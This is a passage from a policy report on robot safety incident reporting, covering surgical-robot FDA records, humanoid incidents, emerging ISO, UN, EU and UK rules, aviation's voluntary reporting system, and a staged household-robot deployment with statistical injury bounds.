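The medical-device rule has also produced the longest public record of robots working on people. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) covers 10,624 reports involving surgical robots that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in others an instrument sparked or moved unintentionally. In about 10% of the reports, the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule.

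Malfunctions made up about three quarters of these reports. The crash-reporting rules for cars would have left out most of these malfunctions, but engineers need to know about them to find a weak cable or a cracked tip before it hurts someone. Surgeries can also be counted, so the researchers could calculate a rate. They found that reported deaths and injuries had stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures since 2007, even as the total number of reports grew.

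The accuracy of that rate depends on the reporting. In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, Cooper and colleagues compared the FDA's records with news stories and court files, and found cases that had reached the agency late, with errors or not at all. The manufacturer Intuitive Surgical attributed a jump in malfunction reports around 2012 partly to a change in its own reporting practice, the same problem that made Apple's disengagement rate so hard to interpret. The FDA warns that its database can't establish how often a device fails, because reports may be incomplete or unverified and usually don't include the number of times the device was used. Later studies of newer machines, such as robots for knee replacement, have the same gaps in their data.

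These gaps appeared even though a surgeon controls the robot throughout, trained staff are watching, and the hospital keeps a record of the operation. Homes lack these conditions, so household reports would probably miss more. The surgical data are also of little use for understanding learned control, since these robots mainly carried out a surgeon's movements.

### Known incidents and disputes

There is no public list of humanoid incidents that could be used to calculate a rate, and most of the known cases became public by accident. In a June 2026 video from a public show in China, a humanoid kicked a small child. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes it as an accidental kick during a martial arts routine and says it ended well. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) asks who would be to blame. Nobody can tell from the footage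 alone, because a fixed routine, a learned policy or a person with a controller could produce the same kick. In another video, a robot training for a competition in China hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*).

A lawsuit can make an incident public years later. A parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, alleges that a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her down at work in the fall of 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). If a hospital had admitted her for treatment that day, her employer would have had to file a workplace report, but Starship, which had the robot's data, would not have.

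Workplace records can contain very little detail. In 2019 a robotic arm ruptured the intestines of an employee who had entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed its interlocked door. The summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* draws on a government document and gives the injury and the time, but not why the arm moved.

Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the refrigerator incident happened as he described, it was a warning that ordinary injury reports would not have captured.

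*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites an estimate by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for learning from failures. The figure is a guess, and iMerit has a commercial interest in the argument. Humanoids do still seem to be behind, since California was collecting takeover reports before any company there carried the public without a driver.

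### Standards in preparation

Existing safety standards don't fully cover robots that balance. According to a proposal for a new standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards don't account for untrained users.

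The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not be finished until 2028. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that balances by itself but walks only where a remote worker steers it can fall just as hard as one the standard covers, yet it could be excluded.

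Robots in homes come under a different standard, ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition ISO is replacing. The revision had reached its final draft by mid-2026, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* says it takes account of physical contact between people and robots. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the update sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The criticism about enforcement is a little unfair, because ISO can't enforce its standards and depends on regulators and customers to require them. The lack of limits and tests is more serious, since two makers could reach different conclusions about the risk of a dropped pan and both claim to have followed the standard.

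China is moving faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national humanoid standards, according to *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (Gasgoo, 2026). A draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. On December 2, 2026, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on ethical design, along with eight other mandatory projects, including electrical and mechanical safety. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which would let investigators link several reports to one machine, as a vehicle identification number does.

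The same proposal would require companies to protect private scenes automatically, delete data within set times and permanently destroy the data in scrapped robots. Families have good reason to want these protections from a machine with cameras. But unless the final text exempts incidents, a company could lawfully delete the only recording of the dropped pan before anyone asks to see it.

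## Designing a staged robot deployment

A company that plans to sell household robots can decide what to record before its first incident, whereas California and NHTSA had to correct their rules while the cars were on the road. The table pairs the main weaknesses of the self-driving incident reports with remedies for robots. The evidence for the weaknesses is mostly good, but the remedies are largely inferred from other fields or from statistics, not from trials with home robots.

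| Weakness in the car record | Remedy for robots | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Companies judged which takeovers safety required | Physical thresholds decide what counts as an event | Strong on the problem; California's braking threshold is too new to judge |
| Federal crash files contain no mileage | Hours worked, split by task and setting | Strong: the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo |
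| Nobody outside could compare software versions | The version on every event and every hour worked | Inference from statistics |
| Companies held the full logs, and some filed late or left out facts | An automatic log that the company doesn't control alone | Strong on the problem; the remedy is inference |
| One crash could fill six rows | One record per event, which everyone involved updates | Strong: NHTSA reduced duplicate filing in 2025 |
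| Near misses and remote help mostly went unreported | Automatic records of both, plus protected reports from staff | Moderate, mainly from aviation |
| Outsiders found failures that the reports had missed | A channel for bystanders, hospitals and public agencies | Strong for streets, weaker for homes |

### Events, hours and logs

A robot could be required to record an event whenever it drops anything sharp, hotter than 60°C or heavier than 1 kg within two metres of a person. A heavy pan that lands 30 cm from a child would then count, and nobody at the company would have to judge whether it was dangerous. Other recorded events could include contact above a set force, a fall, someone pressing the stop button, and a remote operator giving advice or taking control. These thresholds are illustrative, and engineers would have to set the real ones from research on injuries.

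A company could tune its software to stay just inside a threshold, so the robot should also record the measured distance, weight and temperature. Analysts could then change the threshold and recount the events. Thresholds also fail if the robot doesn't detect the event, as when Cruise's car never detected the woman underneath it. People in the home therefore need their own way to report events.

An event rate depends as much on the hours counted as on the events. A home robot may be switched on 24 hours a day but work for only three, so dividing by the hours it is switched on makes its event rate look eight times lower. An average over working hours can also hide a much higher rate in one setting. In an invented example, a fleet has 10 events in 10,000 working hours, but eight of them happened in the 500 hours when a robot was carrying something hot with a child in the room. That is 16 events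 per 1,000 hours in that setting and about 0.2 everywhere else. Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to add afterwards.

Planned data storage for automated cars is a good model for the log. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes a scheme in which a car would keep short text entries for routine changes, such as when the system starts driving or a human touches the controls, and store sensor data only around serious events such as collisions. A robot could do the same and send each text entry to an independent body as well as to its maker. For video, it could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. The code reveals nothing about the picture but stops matching if anyone edits the file. The independent body could also check on robots that suddenly stop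 reporting, since they may be the ones in the worst accidents.

Each event should get a single record number when it happens, and the maker, the remote operator and the owner should all add to the record under that number. Outsiders could use a code printed on the robot to open a report form, and their reports should go to the regulator before they go to the company. British law will allow the government to require police and highway authorities to pass on what they know about automated vehicles. For robots in homes, the nearest equivalents to those authorities are hospitals, paramedics and care agencies, and their forms would need a "robot involved" box.

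### Aviation's protected reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. NASA (2023) notes that the United incident foreshadowed the crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted such warnings to reach the whole industry. It asked NASA to collect them because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

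Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and it gives pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew some protection. The regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence. NASA (2021) adds that the person must have had no violation in the previous five years and must have sent the report within 10 days.

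According to NASA (2017), ASRS had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts by September 2017, or about one alert for every 234 reports. Wiles notes in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that it now receives about 100,000 reports a year. These numbers are good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if it is safe to do so. They don't show how many crashes the alerts prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons too. They also can't show how often something goes wrong, because reporting is voluntary.

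A protected reporting channel for robots would suit remote operators, repair technicians and carers, who notice things that no sensor records. Before the crash in Tempe, such a channel might have let Uber's safety drivers tell someone outside the company what they knew about pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, though this is a guess. The protection should cover only individuals, because companies could otherwise escape penalties by reporting everything.

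### Monitoring rules outside the United States

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, fit a data recorder, monitor their cars in use, and report on how they perform, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on this monitoring and on safety cases than on tests with a fixed pass mark, in a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

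The definitions of reportable events are therefore very important, and they have been contentious. One proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would have removed "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because the automated car doesn't cause every collision. That is true, but the change would again let the company judge which collisions count. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested further changes, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

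The UN rules have no track record yet. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale will become binding around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the United States takes part through a separate agreement that lets each country decide what to adopt.

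Since 2022, EU rules have required manufacturers to report critical occurrences without delay. The European Commission defines these as collisions, with the system engaged, that leave someone needing medical help, deploy an airbag, or cause damage above "a certain threshold", which the definition doesn't specify. Manufacturers must also send yearly totals per hour or per kilometre, including the times a remote operator dealt with a major failure. Similar duties for robots would fill two of the biggest gaps in the US car record.

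The EU also stages deployment by fleet size. It has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and in March 2026 it began lifting that limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets extra tests for this use. Starting with a slow, narrow task makes sense for robots too. But small fleets produce few serious events, so they offer little evidence of whether the reporting works.

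Britain's law is the strongest on careless or dishonest reports. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government make a company name one person responsible for its safety information. The government can also demand documents and interviews, and can suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. If the company gives false information, both it and the named person commit an offence, though the government had yet to bring that section into force. The risk of prosecution would have given a manager at Cruise a good reason to check the paralegal's crash report.

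According to the Department for Transport, Britain also plans to have inspectors study incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and the officials who impose sanctions will not be able to obtain the inspectors' evidence. The plan has no results yet. Almost all of the Act needs further regulations, according to Wright, Argo and Machin (2026) in *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027.

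### Safety cases under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles. A company that follows it writes a safety case that backs each claim about the product with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a standard that sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. They also recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong.

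For example, a company might claim that its robot rarely drops a hot pan. Its evidence could be 3,000 carries without a drop, which puts the upper bound on the drop rate at about one per 1,000 carries. One defeater would be that every handle in the test was dry. The bound is also too high, because a family whose robot carries a hot pan three times a day could still see about one drop a year.

UL 4600 also calls for companies to track indicators that would show a claim to be false after deployment. This may be its most useful idea for robots, since each dropped pan would force engineers to revisit a particular claim. The nuclear industry has long used safety cases, but its experience is weak evidence that they prevent injuries from learned software. A company can also write a persuasive case for a poor product, so someone independent has to look for reasons the claims could be false that the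 company left out.

### A household robot in four stages

Suppose a company has robots that each do laundry, tidying and simple kitchen work for 20 hours a week, or about 1,000 hours a year. The table applies the rule of three to the hours at each stage, assuming nobody suffers a serious injury, meaning one that needs hospital treatment. The fleet sizes and triggers are invented.

| Stage | Hours | Upper bound, serious injuries per million hours | What triggers a pause | What a retrained network resets |
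|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised site: 20 robots in mock homes, with staff beside them | 10,000 | 300 | A fall near a person, or contact above the force limit | The hours for every task it affects |
| Staffed homes: 50 homes, with a trained attendant present | 50,000 | 60 | A serious injury, or the same near miss in two homes | Affected tasks go back to the site first |
| Remotely watched homes: 500 homes, with one watcher for ten robots | 500,000 | 6 | The same, or calls for help that wait over a minute | Event counts restart, and staffed homes get the update first |
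| Wider release: 10,000 homes | 10 million a year | 0.3 | A serious injury, or too many near misses of one kind | Event counts restart, and 5% of homes get the update first |

Even if no serious injuries occur during the staffed stage, the company can't rule out a rate of one a year in every 17 homes. If the record stays clean, that upper bound falls to one in every 167 homes after the remotely watched stage and about one in 3,300 after a year of wider release. These figures are the highest rates consistent with a clean record, not forecasts.

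Attendants in the staffed homes will have prevented some injuries, for example by catching a falling pan, so the number of times they stepped in is more informative than the number of injuries. Managers shouldn't reward attendants for stepping in less often, since that would give them a reason to hesitate, as disengagement rankings did for safety drivers.

The jumps between stages are dangerous. If the true rate were 60 per million hours, the 500,000 hours in remotely watched homes would produce 30 serious injuries. The company should start that stage with about 16,000 hours in homes without small children, hot pans or stairs. It can then double the total five times, with a review before each step. If there have been no serious injuries in the earlier hours, and the homes and tasks stay similar, this limits the likely harm in each block to about three serious injuries. If the company adds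 children or hot pans, it should start a new count of hours for those conditions.

The company should pause a task across the whole fleet, because the robots share their software. If one robot burns someone with a pan, all of them should stop carrying hot things but can keep folding towels. After a single serious injury, the company would need about 790,000 hours to reach the same upper bound on the serious injury rate that it would have reached in 500,000 hours with none.

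Near misses can trigger a pause much earlier than injuries. Suppose the old software drops something hot near a person four times per 100,000 hours on average, and the company pauses an update if it reaches eight such drops in 100,000 hours. Under this rule, the company will pause an update that leaves the rate unchanged about 5% of the time. It will pause an update that doubles the rate 55% of the time, and one that triples it 91% of the time.

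In the wider release, 5% of homes produce 10,000 hours a week, so checking an update over 100,000 hours takes ten weeks. A company that retrains its network every month would replace each version before finishing the check. Using more homes would shorten the check but expose more families to a bad update. Security fixes can't wait ten weeks, so engineers should keep them separate from changes to how the robot moves. A correction to one known rule in ordinary code, like Pony.ai's, might need only a new round of tests.

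### What these hours can't prove

A year in 10,000 homes is too short to show that deaths would be rare in a wider deployment. Even if no one died, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 deaths per million hours, which would mean 300 deaths a year in a million homes. Lowering that bound to 10 deaths a year would take 300 million hours, or 30 years with 10,000 homes. A company could collect those hours in months with a million robots, but it would then discover any fatal risk only after exposing its customers to it.

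Risk in rare settings is nearly as hard to bound. If a small child is within reach in 1% of working hours, the 10 million hours include only 100,000 such hours, and the bound for them is 30 serious injuries per million hours. The bound is weaker still for hours when a child and a hot pan are both within reach.

When estimating the risk of a failure that hits every robot at once, the number of software updates matters more than the number of hours the robots have run. With one update every ten weeks, the fleet gets about five a year. If none of the five causes a fleet-wide failure, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 45%. Past hours are even weaker evidence about the risk of an attacker taking control of the fleet. Some harms are too gradual to record as incidents, such as an older person losing strength because the robot does all the lifting.

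Makers have to limit these harms through design instead. A light robot with weak motors can't hit anyone very hard, whatever its software does. Makers can also program the robot not to carry boiling water, and they can stagger updates so that a bad one doesn't reach every home on the same day.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Many families won't want a camera that reports on their kitchen. The robot could send only text entries out of the home and store short encrypted clips of events. The household would decide whether to share the clips, except that investigators could demand one after a serious injury. The British government is considering making companies keep certain car data for 39 months, which covers the three-year limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. The same period would suit a robot's text log. Because even text can show when a family is at home, the public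 should see only totals and short descriptions. Protecting the privacy of visitors and cleaners is harder, since the robot may record them without their consent.

The staff would cost more than the paperwork. At $30 an hour, the attendants in staffed homes would cost $1.5 million. With one watcher for ten robots, the 500,000 remotely watched hours would cost another $1.5 million. The $3 million total is the price of 150 NEO robots, which a large company could easily afford but a start-up might not. A regulator could help by running the log server and supplying the software for it. A small firm could also skip much of the testing by selling a narrower robot, such as one that only folds laundry and can't lift a pan. Exempting small firms from reporting would be a mistake, because their software tends to be the least tested.

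Companies will also object that the records reveal trade secrets. The British Act offers a reasonable compromise. It bars disclosures that would harm someone's commercial interests, unless the law provides for them or the person disclosing reasonably considers them necessary for the law's purpose. For robots, a regulator could publish what happened without the detailed sensor data and replace version names with neutral codes. Outsiders could then see whether version 15 drops more items than version 14 without learning what changed.

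Incident reporting can punish candid companies. Suppose two fleets each have 100 near misses, but one records 90 of them and the other only 30. The company that records more looks three times worse. Auditors could estimate what share of events each fleet records by staging some, for example by making robots drop test objects beside a dummy. If the fleets record 90% and 30% of the staged events, dividing each fleet's reported near misses by its recording rate gives 100 for both. The correction would be rough, because staged drops may be easier to detect than real ones, but it would give companies a reason to improve their sensors instead of ignoring events.

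### The cost of delay

If robots prevent injuries, every extra month of testing allows injuries they could have prevented. The best-known version of this argument is about cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures modelled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over decades.

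The argument is sound if the cars are 10% safer, but Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed that nobody can establish this before release. A company that releases too early may therefore put out a car that is worse than human drivers. Even a car that is safer on average may pose a new danger to one group, such as pedestrians. The argument works better against waiting for near-perfect cars than against releasing them in stages, since a staged release lets some people benefit while the evidence grows.

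The argument for early release is weaker for household robots, because human driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year and folding laundry causes almost no deaths. Among household robots, the argument is probably strongest for one that helps frail people avoid falls. Suppose such a robot prevents 10 serious injuries per million hours of use, and 10,000 homes would each use it for 1,000 hours a year. If it also causes two serious injuries per million hours, delaying its release by a year leads to 80 more injuries. If it causes 30, the same delay prevents 200.

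The company can't reliably tell these two robots apart after 50,000 hours in staffed homes, but it usually can after 500,000 hours in remotely watched homes, because by then the dangerous robot would have caused about 15 serious injuries and the safer one about one. The company therefore has good reason to finish the remotely watched stage before a wide release, and to do so as quickly as the reviews allow.

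The figure of 10 prevented injuries is hypothetical. A company that wants to rely on such a benefit should have to measure it. It could hold a lottery among the households on its waiting list, deliver robots to the winners first, and compare injuries in those households with injuries in the households still waiting.
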